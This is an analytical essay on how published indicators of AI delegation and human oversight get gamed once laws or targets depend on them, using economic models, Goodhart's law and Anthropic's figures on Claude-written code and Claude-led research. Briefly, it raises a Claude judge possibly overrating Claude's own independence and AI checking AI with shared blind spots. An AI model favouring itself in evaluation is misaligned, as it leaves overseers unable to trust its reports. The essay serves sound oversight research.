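# How official indicators of AI delegation and oversight would be gamed once policy depends on them

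## What AI indicators measure and why policy use puts pressure on them

An indicator is a published number, such as the unemployment rate, that people take as a measure of something they cannot observe directly. Governments, investors and AI developers now use indicators of how much work organisations hand to AI and how well people supervise it. Statistical offices produce a few of these indicators, but most come from the organisations they describe, whose finances, legal duties or reputation increasingly depend on the numbers.

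A hypothetical insurance company states in its annual report that AI decides 45% of its claims. It counts a claim as an AI decision whenever software drafts the outcome, and outsiders have little reason to care how it counts. Parliament then passes a law requiring any insurer that lets AI decide more than half of its claims to pay for an outside audit every year and have an employee review every refusal. Over the following year, the company buys better software and relies on it more, but reports a figure of 43%. It now counts a claim as a human decision if an employee clicked "confirm" at the end, which takes about four seconds. Nobody has lied, and a footnote explains the new method. But the law gave the company a reason to change how it counts, so the reported share fell even though its reliance on AI grew.

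The insurer's 45% is a delegation indicator, which measures how much work or decision-making people hand to AI. The share of refusals that an employee reviews would be an oversight indicator, which measures how far people check AI and can correct it. The insurer is the reporting party, meaning that it supplies the figure and is affected by it. Its stakes are what it gains or loses when the figure changes. The 50% line, where the duties begin, is a threshold. Gaming means improving an indicator without a matching improvement in what it is meant to track. Gaming includes lawful conduct as well as fraud, so the insurer gamed its figure even though it broke no rule.

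### Where the numbers come from

AI developers publish figures about themselves, such as the share of their code that a model writes. They choose the unit, the period and when to publish. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, an Issues in Science and Technology essay on AI oversight, describes how programmers wrote long, repetitive code when employers tied productivity to lines of code. A figure for AI-written code that counts lines has the same weakness.

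In business surveys, a statistical office asks a sample of firms whether they use AI and publishes the share that say yes. A firm that uses AI only to transcribe meetings counts the same as one that uses it to run a warehouse, so the results show how widely AI has spread but very little about how much firms depend on it. The European Commission's *State of the Digital Decade 2026* (2026) reports that 11% of manufacturers used some form of AI in 2024, up from 7% three years earlier, but that they used it most often for administrative work and tasks involving language, and little in production itself.

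Statutory disclosures are answers required by law. The EU's AI Act obliges companies to report serious incidents involving high-risk systems, and employers must state on New York's layoff form whether automation played a part. The legal requirement makes a false answer riskier. It also gives the answer consequences, so a lawyer is likely to review the question before anyone replies.

The last indicators are records of human review, which cover who checked an AI output, the share of outputs checked and how often reviewers overturn them. Regulators want to know whether the reviewer had the time, information, skill and authority to catch an AI error and reverse it, but the logs contain only a name and a timestamp. Data on supervision after release is also scarce in general. According to Issues in Science and Technology, a study that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published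 in March 2026 found that testing before release had become sophisticated, while monitoring of systems in use lacked settled methods and even common terminology.

### Indicators that are already targets

One of the European Union's Digital Decade targets concerns business use of three technologies, and it is set at 75% of enterprises by 2030. The Commission tracks progress for the three together and for each separately, and the results differ a great deal.

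| Share of EU enterprises using | 2025 | Forecast for 2030 | Year 75% is reached without further action |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one of AI, cloud and data analytics | 63.2% | 71.5% | 2033 |
| AI | almost 20% | 54.3% | not before 2035 |
| Intermediate or sophisticated cloud services | 46.7% | 60.6% | not before 2040 |
| Data analytics | 39.9% | 51.9% | 2047 |

The Commission finds the EU exactly on its required path on the combined measure, but on AI alone the EU is at about half the 39.1% that the path requires for 2025. A minister could honestly quote either number. The Digital Decade Board, a group of national experts who advise the Commission, used the AI-only comparison in *A common orientation for the Review of the Digital Decade Policy Programme* (2026) and called AI uptake lagging.

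This target puts little pressure on the firms that fill in the questionnaire, because it attaches no duty or reward to any single firm's answer. National governments have more at stake. Each year the European Commission identifies gaps and recommends measures to them, and in its *2026 State of the Digital Decade package* (2026) it says it hopes to guide digital spending in the next long-term EU budget. Governments have already listed some €1.4 billion of measures aimed specifically at AI. Still, the people who answer the survey are mostly not the people a poor result would embarrass, which makes the EU figure one of the safer adoption statistics in use.

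That could change when the targets and their definitions are reviewed. The founding decision required a review by 30 June 2026, and the Commission now plans one for 2027. The Digital Decade Board wants the review to look at actual use of technology, which would be better than asking whether a firm has installed it. But the Board's advice on the cloud target also suggests possible indicators of "AI governance maturity" and says companies could assess their own capability to use cloud services. A company can inflate a rating of its own maturity far more easily than its answer to a factual question.

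China's targets are higher and vaguer. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a guideline for the "AI Plus" initiative. According to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Initiative on AI hailed as growth catalyst* (2025), the "penetration rate" of new-generation intelligent terminals and AI agents should pass 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. An AI agent is software that carries out multi-step tasks by itself. The translation by CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the same 70% target for smart terminal devices and intelligent agents, but doesn't specify whether the rate refers to people, firms, devices or tasks. The United States Studies Centre's *Intelligent everything*, an Australian analysis of the policy, points out that the plan gave no guidance on how to measure penetration.

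Official progress figures have not cleared this up. China's planning commission puts the penetration of AI in key industries above 80%, according to Xinhua's *China's AI evolving fast from pilot to application* (2026). Two days later, Global Times' *China's core AI industry exceeds 1.2 trillion yuan* (2026) reported an industry ministry official's figure of more than 30% for manufacturers above a certain size. Xinhua's *Generative AI users in China exceed 700 million* (2026) puts the penetration of generative AI above 50%. All three figures may be correct, since they have different denominators, but none is clearly the quantity in the guideline, and an official who wanted to announce early success could cite one of them.

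Targets have also begun to cover individual industries. ChinaTechNews' *National 'AI Plus Software' Blueprint Promoted as China's State Council Accelerates Integration* (2026) describes a plan under which more than 20,000 large software companies should have AI development platforms by 2028. These platforms can at least be counted, but a company can meet the target with one that its programmers never use.

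### Campbell's law and Goodhart's law

The American psychologist Donald Campbell described the general problem in a 1970s paper, reprinted as Campbell (2011). He studied whether social programmes such as job training and remedial teaching achieve their aims. He wrote that the more any quantitative social indicator "is used for social decision-making", the stronger the temptation to falsify it and the more it tends "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". People now call this Campbell's law, but Campbell described two "pessimistic laws", which are worth distinguishing.

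The first concerns the number itself, as in Campbell's example of the clearance rate, the proportion of crimes that a police department solves. Officers under pressure to raise the rate can wait to record a complaint until they have solved it, which improves the rate without changing policing.

The second concerns the activity that the number measures. Drawing on fieldwork by the sociologist Jerome Skolnick, Campbell described burglars who won lighter sentences by confessing to old unsolved burglaries, because each confession cleared a case. Skolnick believed that many confessed to crimes they had not committed. The pursuit of a higher clearance rate changed who went to prison and for how long. A better record of crimes would expose the missing complaints but would not correct the sentences.

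AI indicators can fail in either way. When the insurer reclassified claims, it corrupted only the number. But a company that wants to report high AI use might order its staff to put every task through a chatbot, including tasks they do better by hand. Its published figure could be accurate while the work got worse, and an auditor who checked only the figure would find nothing wrong.

Campbell called his evidence predominantly anecdotal. He proposed his laws for the United States at least, but thought the problem might be universal, and cited a large literature on the harm that production targets had done in Soviet industry. He also observed that people in Chicago distrusted the voting figures and trusted the census, even though vote counting had elaborate safeguards and the census had very few. Campbell thought they were right, because votes had long decided jobs, money and power, while officials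 had made little political use of census data. This example covers one city and rests on a judgement about trust, with no measurement of error in either count, but it suggests that safeguards alone will not keep a statistic accurate when enough depends on it. Campbell did not think every official statistic would be corrupted, and he named the census and the cost-of-living index as relatively immune to distortion.

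Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, reached a similar idea in monetary policy. In the early 1970s, central banks began to steer by the quantity of money because it had moved in step with national income, and so with inflation. Each tended to choose the definition of money that had tracked income most steadily. By 1975, many of these relationships had broken down. At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once the authorities put pressure on it "for control purposes". Goodhart (2006) repeats this wording in an article about the European Central Bank. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), he describes the remark as a humorous throwaway line based on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

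The oil shock and a property boom and bust would have upset many economic relationships in those years even without targets, but Goodhart's joke reflected his observation that the breakdown seemed most extreme for the measures central banks had chosen as targets. Luck explains part of this, because the best-looking of several noisy relationships will usually look more ordinary later. But luck alone shouldn't make it the worst of them.

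Under Goodhart's law, unlike Campbell's, an indicator can lose its meaning without anyone cheating. After Britain lifted controls on bank lending in 1971, banks competed for deposits by offering better interest rates, and broad money grew far faster than incomes. The banks were doing ordinary business and the figures were accurate, but they no longer meant what they had before.

Goodhart also observed that authorities who announce a target often want to show that they have met it, and may ignore manipulation of the result when they see it. This applies to official adoption rates. China's planning commission, for example, both promotes "AI Plus" and publishes the 80% figure, so it is to some extent a reporting party itself.

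The best-known wording of the idea comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her sentence is easier to remember than Goodhart's but claims more, since it covers any measure and any target, while he described a tendency in statistical relationships under the pressure of control. Her article, *'Improving ratings'*, dealt with the audit of British universities, where inspectors examined the institutional arrangements for providing education more than the education itself. An oversight indicator can likewise end up measuring arrangements more than the quality of review, because it is much easier to show that a company has a review procedure, with staff assigned to it, than to show that a reviewer would notice a mistake.

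Lawmakers still have a decent reason to use numbers. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article on legal rules for new technology, borrows an example from the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer: a speed limit of 55 is easier to follow and enforce than an instruction to drive safely, even though it forbids some safe driving and allows some unsafe driving. The article also shows that a rule can fail when nobody is gaming it. In 1992 the US Congress passed a law on home taping whose definition of a digital recording left out anything stored on a computer hard drive. Portable MP3 players arrived a few years later, a court held that the law did not cover them, and the law was obsolete within six years. AI is changing faster than home audio did, so some indicators of AI use will lose their meaning through age alone, and a change in a figure does not by itself prove that someone has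 tampered with it.

### Which way the pressure runs

The direction of the error is easy to guess in Campbell's examples. Police departments want high clearance rates, so readers can at least suspect that the true rate is lower. Readers of delegation indicators have no such rule of thumb, because different audiences reward different answers.

Investors may take a high share of AI work as a sign of low costs and good prospects, and governments with adoption targets also want the share to rise. Software vendors add to this pressure. Gartner (2026), a consultancy, warns of "agent washing", in which vendors repackage older automation tools as platforms for AI agents. By its count, only 17% of organisations had deployed agents, but another 42% planned to do so within twelve months, which gives vendors many potential buyers for relabelled products. Relabelling can distort a survey even when firms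 answer honestly, because a manager who bought an "AI agent" will say that the company uses one.

Other audiences give companies reasons to report a lower figure. A regulator may attach audits and liability to heavy AI use, as in the insurer's case. Employees may take a high share as a sign of coming redundancies, and customers may not want a machine to decide their claims. Companies would also have reason to report less AI use to a tax authority if a government taxed automated work or tied a subsidy to keeping staff. There is less evidence for downward pressure than for upward pressure, and much of the case rests on incentives. The closest data come from firms that considered AI and decided against it. The Commission reports that 53% of them cited unclear legal consequences and 49% cited worries about data protection and privacy. Their answers do not prove that other firms conceal the AI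 they use, but legal exposure is clearly a concern for companies, and those that fear it have a motive to play down the AI in their software.

Companies are mostly under pressure to report high values on oversight indicators, since regulators and customers like to hear that a person is checking. But human review costs money, and a company that has told its shareholders that its AI needs little supervision will be reluctant to publish how many people it employs to supervise it.

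A company facing all of these pressures in the same year might tell investors that AI handles 60% of its work and a regulator 43%, with a defensible definition behind each figure. Comparisons between firms lose their meaning when some inflate their figures and others understate them. If every company exaggerated by the same proportion, rankings and trends would still be accurate, and readers could discount the figures. A firm can also switch from inflating to understating on the day a new law takes effect, and its published series will then show a fall in AI use that never happened.

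## A simple model of how stakes destroy the information in an indicator

Readers can still learn something from a figure when the party reporting it has a reason to distort it. A small economic model shows how much they can learn and what that depends on. Suppose the insurer's country replaces the 50% threshold with an annual fee, which every insurer pays for each percentage point of its decisions that AI makes and nobody reviews. Insurers calculate this share themselves, so each can save money by understating it.

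### One firm's report

Let x be a firm's true share of unreviewed AI decisions and r the share it reports, both in percentage points. Each reported point costs the firm g, so its fee is g × r. The firm can reduce the fee by misreporting, which means supplying a figure that differs from the true value under the agreed definition. But misreporting has costs of its own, such as the work of altering records and the risk of a fine. In the model these come to

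(k/2)(r − x)²

where k is high if false figures are hard to produce or easy to detect. Because the formula squares the gap, a gap twice as wide costs four times as much. This is a simplification, but a sensible one. A firm can pass off a gap of two points as a clerical error, whereas a gap of thirty requires false records and employees who keep quiet about them.

The firm chooses the report that minimises its total cost, gr + (k/2)(r − x)². Lowering the report by another point saves g in fees. It also widens the gap, which adds about k(x − r) to the cost of misreporting. The firm stops where the saving equals the added cost, so g = k(x − r), and therefore

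r = x − g/k

Suppose a firm's true share is 60, g = 2 and k = 0.1, with money in thousands of euros. The firm understates its share by 2/0.1 = 20 points and reports 40. An honest report would cost €120,000 in fees. Reporting 40 costs €80,000 in fees and €20,000 in misreporting costs, or €100,000 in all. Reporting 30 would raise the total to €105,000.

The gap, g/k, does not depend on x. If all insurers have the same g and k, a firm with a true share of 80 reports 60 and a firm with 50 reports 30. A regulator who knows the bias can add 20 points to every report and recover the true figures. The insurers have then put effort into misreporting without fooling anyone. Each still has a reason to continue, because an insurer that honestly reported a share of 60 would pay a higher fee and the regulator would take its true share to be 80.

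This correction works only while the regulator knows the current value of g/k. If the fee rises from 2 to 3, the bias grows to 30 points and every report falls by ten points, even though no firm reviews any more decisions. A regulator who still added 20 would conclude that the higher fee had worked. The correction also fails near zero. With a bias of 20, firms with true shares of 5 and 15 would both report zero, so the regulator could not tell them apart.

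### Firms that misreport by different amounts

Real firms differ in both g and k. A listed insurer with outside auditors runs a greater risk when it misreports than a small private one does, and a firm that is short of cash has more reason to avoid the fee. Suppose a second insurer has a true share of 50 and a k of 0.4. It understates by only 5 points and reports 45. The first insurer has a true share of 60 but reports 40. The second firm reviews more of its AI's decisions but looks worse, and adding 20 points to both reports leaves them in the wrong order.

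The same thing happens across a whole industry. The standard deviation of a set of figures is roughly how far a typical one lies from the average, and the variance is the standard deviation squared. If firms' biases vary independently of their true shares, the two variances add up, and the share of the variation in reports that reflects the truth is

var(x) / (var(x) + var(bias))

If the true shares have a standard deviation of 10 points and the biases have one of 5, true differences between firms account for 100/(100 + 25) = 0.8 of the variance in the reported shares. Each firm's bias is g/k, so doubling the fee doubles every bias and raises the standard deviation of the biases to 10 points. The fraction then falls to 100/(100 + 100) = 0.5. At four times the original fee, it is 100/(100 + 400) = 0.2.

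| Fee per point | Standard deviation of bias | Share of variation that reflects truth | Pairs of firms in the wrong order | Typical error of the best estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 points | 0.8 | 15% | 4.5 points |
| Doubled | 10 points | 0.5 | 25% | 7.1 points |
| Quadrupled | 20 points | 0.2 | 35% | 8.9 points |

The percentages of misordered pairs assume that true shares and biases both follow a bell curve. The best estimate corrects for the average bias and then moves each firm's figure towards the industry average. At the original fee, for example, a firm that reports ten points more than the average is probably about eight points above it. Assuming that every firm was average would typically be wrong by 10 points, and at the quadrupled fee the best estimate from the reports is only slightly more accurate than that. Taking the reports at face value at that fee would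 be worse than ignoring them, because the typical error would be 20 points even after a correction for the average bias. The calculations also ignore the fact that firms can't report a share below zero. At high fees many firms would report exactly zero, and readers would learn even less.

### Readers who expect gaming

*Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) proves a more general version of this result. The people or firms in its model differ in their "natural action", which is what they would do if nobody were judging them, and in their "gaming ability", which is how easily they can improve on that action. As the stakes rise, observers learn more about gaming ability and less about natural actions. In the insurer example, 80% of the variation in reports at the quadrupled fee reflects differences in how far each firm is willing and able to misreport.

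Their theorem holds for a broad class of costs and payoffs, not just the squared cost used above, as Frankel and Kartik (2020) note in slides on their later work. It also covers readers who expect gaming and discount the reports accordingly, so alert readers do not solve the problem.

Discounting does soften the loss of information. Suppose the insurers pay no fee but lose customers, who react to what they believe a firm's true share is. Customers who distrust the reports react less to them, which gives each firm less reason to misreport. An equation in a follow-up paper, Frankel and Kartik's *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019), can be used to calculate where this process settles. With the insurers' numbers, the share of truth is about 0.85 at the original stakes, 0.68 when they double and 0.50 when they quadruple, compared with 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 under a fixed fee.

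A single powerful reader can do better by promising to underuse the data. In the doubled case, readers give a weight of 0.68 to differences between reports. Frankel and Kartik calculate that a single reader should commit to about 0.59, which weakens the incentive to misreport and raises the share of truth to 0.74. The promise is hard to keep because, once the better reports arrive, the reader would gain by giving them more weight. In a market with many competing readers, none has a reason to underuse the data.

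*Muddled Information* also shows that revealing a figure to more observers can make it less informative for the existing ones. An insurer that reports its share confidentially to a supervisor only has to consider the supervisor's reaction. If the supervisor publishes the figure, investors and customers react too, the stakes rise, and the supervisor may learn less from the figure than before.

All these calculations assume that a firm's bias is unrelated to its true share, which may be too optimistic. Firms that leave the most decisions unreviewed may also be the least scrupulous about reporting them. If a firm with a share of 40 understates it by 10 points and a firm with a share of 60 understates it by 30, both report 30, and their reports no longer distinguish them. Frankel and Kartik consider a similar pattern plausible among online sellers, because those who pay for fake reviews may also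 skimp on product quality.

Research on company accounts suggests that a regulator would find it difficult to estimate each firm's bias and subtract it. Bertomeu, Cheynel and colleagues explain that investors who know a manager's incentives only imprecisely cannot work out how much bias to remove, which lets the manager add noise to the accounts. *Who's Gaming the System?* (2024), a paper on detecting manipulation, proves that under its assumptions nobody can determine exactly how strongly a given party is inclined to game. For example, a health insurer that reports many serious diagnoses may be exaggerating, or it may have sicker customers.

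The paper partly solves this by estimating how differently two parties would report on comparable cases, and ranking the parties on that basis. An AI regulator could in principle use the same method to find which insurers skew their figures most. It would then know where to send inspectors, but not how many points to add to each report to correct it.

### Effort that moves to the measured task

In the reporting model, the insurers change only their figures. Campbell's second claim was that indicators also distort the work itself, and the standard model of this comes from the economics of pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, consider a worker with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Their main example is a proposal to pay teachers based on pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills in the exam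 and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and the ability to write and speak well.

Reviewing AI decisions has the same structure. An insurer can count how many refusals an employee reviews, but it cannot easily see how carefully the employee reads them. In eight hours, an employee can review 40 refusals at twelve minutes each. If the insurer pays a bonus for each refusal reviewed, the same employee can review 160 at three minutes each. The insurer's count is accurate both times.

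The model also gives the right size for the bonus. Let B₁ be the value of an extra hour spent on the measured task, B₂ the value of an extra hour on the unmeasured task, and d the number of hours of unmeasured work that each extra measured hour displaces. If the measurement is perfect, the best reward per measured hour is

B₁ − d × B₂

Suppose an hour spent reviewing more refusals is worth €20, an hour of careful reading is worth €60, and each extra hour spent on the number of reviews takes half an hour away from careful reading. The formula gives €20 − €30 = −€10, so the insurer should pay no bonus for the number of reviews, even though reviews are useful and it can count them perfectly.

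If doing the measured task makes the unmeasured one easier, d is negative and the best reward is larger than B₁. For example, an insurer might count written explanations of refusals instead of completed reviews, because an employee usually has to read the file to explain a refusal. Whether a target for human review does harm therefore depends on whether people can reach it faster by reviewing less carefully.

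Holmstrom and Milgrom go further for jobs that are worthless without the unmeasured part. Their example is a home renovation, where the owner can measure whether the builder finishes on time but not the builder's attention to detail. In their model, any bonus for punctuality draws all of the builder's effort into speed, so a fixed fee is best. This assumes that builders will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus and don't mind how they divide it between speed and detail. If an employee would not review carefully without a specific reward for it, dropping the target would not bring careful reviewing back.

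Actual pay practices fit the theory fairly well. Holmstrom and Milgrom observe that piece rates are relatively rare in manufacturing and that factories using them often monitor quality closely. But this pattern could have other explanations, and we can't tell from it how much effort shifts when an employer introduces a target.

AI may widen the gap between measured and unmeasured work. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) observe that AI makes measurable tasks ever cheaper, while checking the results still takes human time. In their model, companies find it profitable to deploy AI whose work nobody has verified, so measured activity grows while hidden faults build up. They also warn against using AI to check AI, because both systems may have the same blind spots. These predictions are theoretical, but they are a good reason to be wary of any oversight indicator that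 counts an automated check as a review.

### Four variants of Goodhart's law

An indicator can also fail when the reporting party neither misreports nor shifts its effort. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that people tend to lump together as Goodhart's law: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

The regressional variant comes from ordinary noise. Suppose a regulator inspects a random sample of files at each insurer and gives an award to the ten with the best results. Some of the winners will have had lucky samples. If the standard deviation is 5 points for the sampling error and 10 for the true shares, a firm that looks 20 points better than average is really only about 16 points better. The formula is the same as in the reporting model, even though all the insurers here are honest. Larger samples reduce the problem,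 but Manheim and Garrabrant point out that no inexact measure can avoid it.

In the extremal variant, a relationship that holds over the usual range breaks down outside it. A regulator might notice that, among insurers that review between 5% and 20% of their AI's decisions, those that review more catch more errors. If it then requires all insurers to review 100%, an insurer that used to review 20% and hires nobody new can spend only a fifth as much time on each decision, and may catch fewer errors than before. The regulator's evidence was sound, but it came only from insurers whose reviewers had enough time to read each decision they reviewed.

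The causal variant occurs when the authority's own action breaks the link between the indicator and the goal. A ministry might find that firms with high AI use grow faster, when in fact good management causes both. If it pays for every firm's chatbot licences, AI use will rise but growth may not. The ministry could find this out beforehand by giving licences to a random group of firms.

The adversarial variant involves another party with goals of its own. The misreporting insurers are an example, and Manheim and Garrabrant consider this variant the closest to Campbell's law. It includes the "cobra effect", named after a supposed episode in colonial India in which the authorities paid for dead cobras and people bred them for the reward. Similarly, if a government paid a subsidy for each AI decision reviewed by a person, a company could have its software split every claim into ten trivial decisions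 and have an employee approve all ten.

Audits raise the cost of misreporting, k, so they help against adversarial gaming. They would do little about the other variants, because an auditor would find nothing false in the award winners' files or in the ministry's figures for AI use.

### Whether every target becomes useless

None of these models supports Strathern's broad version of Goodhart's law, in which every target spoils the measure. If all firms face the same fee but differ in k, the variance of their biases is g² × var(1/k), and the share of variation in reports that reflects the truth is

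var(x) / (var(x) + g² × var(1/k))

This falls as the fee rises but never reaches zero. At half the original fee it would be 0.94, and most readers would hardly notice the distortion. If misreporting became twice as costly for every firm, the regulator could double the fee without losing more information. If k were the same for every firm, the reports would remain fully informative at any fee that kept the reported values above zero.

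The formula also implies that the indicator can become less informative when the policy works. Suppose that firms with high shares of unreviewed decisions improve until the standard deviation of the true shares falls from 10 points to 5. At the original fee, the share of truth drops from 0.8 to 0.5, although firms misreport no more than before, because the remaining differences between them are small relative to the biases. An indicator that identified the worst firms well may therefore rank firms poorly once they have all become decent.

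An experiment in Kenya with 1,557 participants gives some idea of how large the loss can be in practice. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, built a smartphone app that recorded how people used their phones, much as some lenders do to calculate credit scores. They first paid people to change particular habits, to find out how hard each habit was to fake. Participants changed their outgoing calls and texts more readily than incoming ones, and texts more readily than calls. They found it easier to change the average length of their calls than how much call length varied.

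The researchers then offered participants up to 1,000 shillings if the app classified them as, for example, high earners. When participants learned how the classification worked, the predictive performance of standard formulas fell by 23% on average. The performance of a formula designed to account for how hard each habit was to fake fell by only about 8%.

These losses are far from total, but they probably understate the problem for AI indicators. The participants had money at stake even while the formula was secret, so the figures measure only the loss from disclosing it, which is part of the total loss from turning phone use into a target. The rewards were also small, and a company that stands to lose millions can hire people to work on its figures full time. The experiment is better evidence that some behaviours are much harder to fake than others, and that a formula can take advantage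 of this.

Björkegren and colleagues found that manipulation improved the predictions in some of their simulations. This can happen when the people a formula is meant to identify are also the ones who can most easily change their behaviour to fit it. The same might be true of records of AI review if they were detailed enough. An insurer whose employees read the files can easily give the reasons for each decision they reversed, while one whose employees only click "confirm" would have to invent them.

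## Choosing what counts as AI work or human review

A company can often get the number it wants more easily by choosing what to count than by altering its records and hoping that nobody checks them. Every entry in its records is then true, so an auditor has no false figure to find, and the cost that restrained the insurers in the model almost disappears.

### One workload, several shares

Suppose that in one month a company's AI completes 900 tasks that would each take a person ten minutes, and its employees complete 100 tasks that take twenty hours each. AI did 90% of the tasks, but its share is only about 7% when measured by the time people would need to do all the work (150 of 2,150 hours).

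The company can also leave out tasks shorter than an hour as too trivial to track. If employees asked a chatbot for help with 60 of the long tasks, the company can count every task in which AI took any part as AI work.

| What the company counts | AI's share |
|---|---|
| Tasks that AI completed | 90% |
| The same, by hours a person would need | 7% |
| Tasks of an hour or more that AI completed | 0% |
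| Tasks in which AI took any part | 96% |
| The same, by hours a person would need | 63% |

The choice of measure also affects trends. If AI takes over ten of the long tasks the next month, its share by count rises from 90% to 91%, while its share by working time more than doubles, to 16%. A company that wanted to reassure its staff would publish the count because it shows the smaller increase.

Working time is the better unit for most questions about jobs, but it also counts work that nobody would have done without AI. Suppose AI is so cheap that the company has it do 9,000 more ten-minute tasks that were not worth doing before. AI's share by working time rises from 7% to 45%, although employees do the same work as before. A comment on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, calls the fraction of work done by AI relatively useless as a measure because having AI changes which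 work a company does.

### How much of Anthropic's code Claude writes

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published several such shares about its own work. Its *When AI builds itself* puts Claude's share of the code merged into the company's codebase at more than 80% as of May 2026. A footnote defines this as the share of lines merged to production that the company can attribute to Claude. People typed only some of the remaining lines, because the attribution system has gaps and other software generated some of the code automatically.

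The company's leaders have publicly estimated 90% or more, but they also count scripts and experimental code. The Decoder used the higher figure in its headline about the same publication. In October 2026, Infobae reported from Anthropic's securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, up ten points from the 80% for May. Some of the rise may be real, but some or all of it may come from counting a wider range of code, since the leaders' broader count had already put the share at 90% or more.

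These figures are good evidence that Anthropic's engineers have largely stopped typing code, but weaker evidence of how much they delegate. One engineer may specify a function in detail and check every line, while another asks for a whole program and merges whatever comes back, and Claude wrote the code in both cases. The share of code written by AI is also a poor measure of productivity. Redwood Research guessed that engineers with 90% AI-written code would be less than twice as productive, because AI lets people generate a lot of very low-value code.

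### What eightfold code output means for research speed

Anthropic also reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. The size of the overstatement is disputed, and it matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at a doubling of the pace of progress.

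Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, tried to work out how much faster the researchers themselves had become. Let M be the factor by which code output grew and β the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. If AI helps only with code, a standard economic formula gives

researcher speed-up = M^β

With M = 8 and half of all time spent on coding, the speed-up is the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

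The formula assumes a particular relationship between coding and the rest of research, but Kwa finds that the estimated speed-up hardly depends on it. If extra code is of little use without more thinking and writing, researchers will spend less time coding. For code output to have grown eightfold, AI must then have made coding about 23 times faster. This frees a lot of time for other work, and the speed-up is 2.75. If code can largely replace other work, researchers will spend nearly all their time coding. AI then need only have made coding about four times faster, and the speed-up is 3.07.

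The result depends much more on whether a line of code is as useful as it used to be. In an early METR experiment, ten developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Kwa takes a central value of 1.83, which cuts the eightfold increase to 4.4. In a version of the model where AI speeds up routine code more than difficult code, the researcher speed-up then falls to about two. Some of the code may also be barely useful, such as a web page for monitoring a program that previously wouldn't have had one. If AI code were one and a half times as wordy and half of it were useless, the amount of useful code would rise only 2.7 times, and the basic formula would give a speed-up of 1.6.

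Kwa replies that wordiness can't explain the recent growth, because AI already wrote most of the code in late 2025, when output had reached 2.5 times its old level. Output then more than tripled. This is a fair argument about wordiness but a weaker one about useless code, which people may produce more of as it gets easier to write. Kwa settles on a speed-up of about 2.5 times and notes that others at METR disagree.

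Speeding up researchers doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount, because progress also depends on computing power. Kwa cites a formula under which a researcher speed-up of 2.8 raises the overall pace by a factor of 1.77, and doubling the pace requires a speed-up of 3.5. Redwood Research guesses in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that doubling requires about 5. Anthropic polled 130 research staff, whose median estimate was that they produced four times as much with its Mythos Preview model as without AI. The company estimated that doubling would take roughly ten times the speed-up it observed, which Redwood Research reads as about 40. So people who agreed on which lines of code counted as AI work could still disagree about how close the company was to doubling its pace.

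The line count has since become harder to interpret. According to Infobae, the securities filing puts daily code per engineer at more than 45 times the 2024 level in the third quarter, up from eight times in the second quarter. Kwa's basic formula would convert this to a researcher speed-up of 6.7. Some of the jump may be real, but the filing refers to code "contributed" and the earlier figure to code "merged", which could be quite different amounts.

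A more direct approach is to look at how fast the models improve, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) does with internal data. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the assessment found that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance.

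This is better evidence on research speed than any line count, but it also depends on what the analysts include. Lorica reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how they treat the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when they add other companies' models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that someone looking only at released models could still argue for a single jump and an otherwise unchanged pace, but that the unreleased models rule this out. Outsiders can't retrace all of these choices, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

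### Research that Claude leads

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a broader measure that covers research as well as code. On this measure, Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August. The measure uses a scale from Epoch AI, a research organisation, that runs from level 0, where AI plays no part, to level 5, where it works without people. AI "leads" at level 4, where it does most of a task from high-level instructions and people only supervise.

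*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes Anthropic's method. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, internal messages and other documents, and sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 categories, 378 of them in the most detailed tier. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of work, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels.

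The same ratings could produce three headlines: Claude works fully autonomously on 0% of the work, leads 26% of it, or at least collaborates on more than 90%. The 26% also depends on where the line for leading (level 4) is drawn. IT之家 gives the share in February as under 1%, and Reuters (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, gives 1% for March. Claude could have become far more capable in six months, or a quarter of the work could have moved from just below that line to just above it.

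A Claude judge might also overrate Claude's independence, or take at face value documents in which employees overrated it. Using Claude as a judge isn't unusual at Anthropic. In Anthropic (2026), Claude also rates how much autonomy customers give it, based on anonymised conversations.

Anthropic has tested a Claude judge for bias in another study. It picked 129 moments where a researcher had taken a wrong turn and asked its models what they would have done next. The judge preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion 64% of the time. On another 127 moments, where the researcher had made a strong move, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. A judge that always sided with Claude would have favoured it in both sets, so the result is somewhat reassuring, but it also shows how much the score depends on which cases are chosen. Anthropic explains that the 64% is not a like-for-like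 comparison with human judgement, but a company that wanted a striking headline could leave out that caveat.

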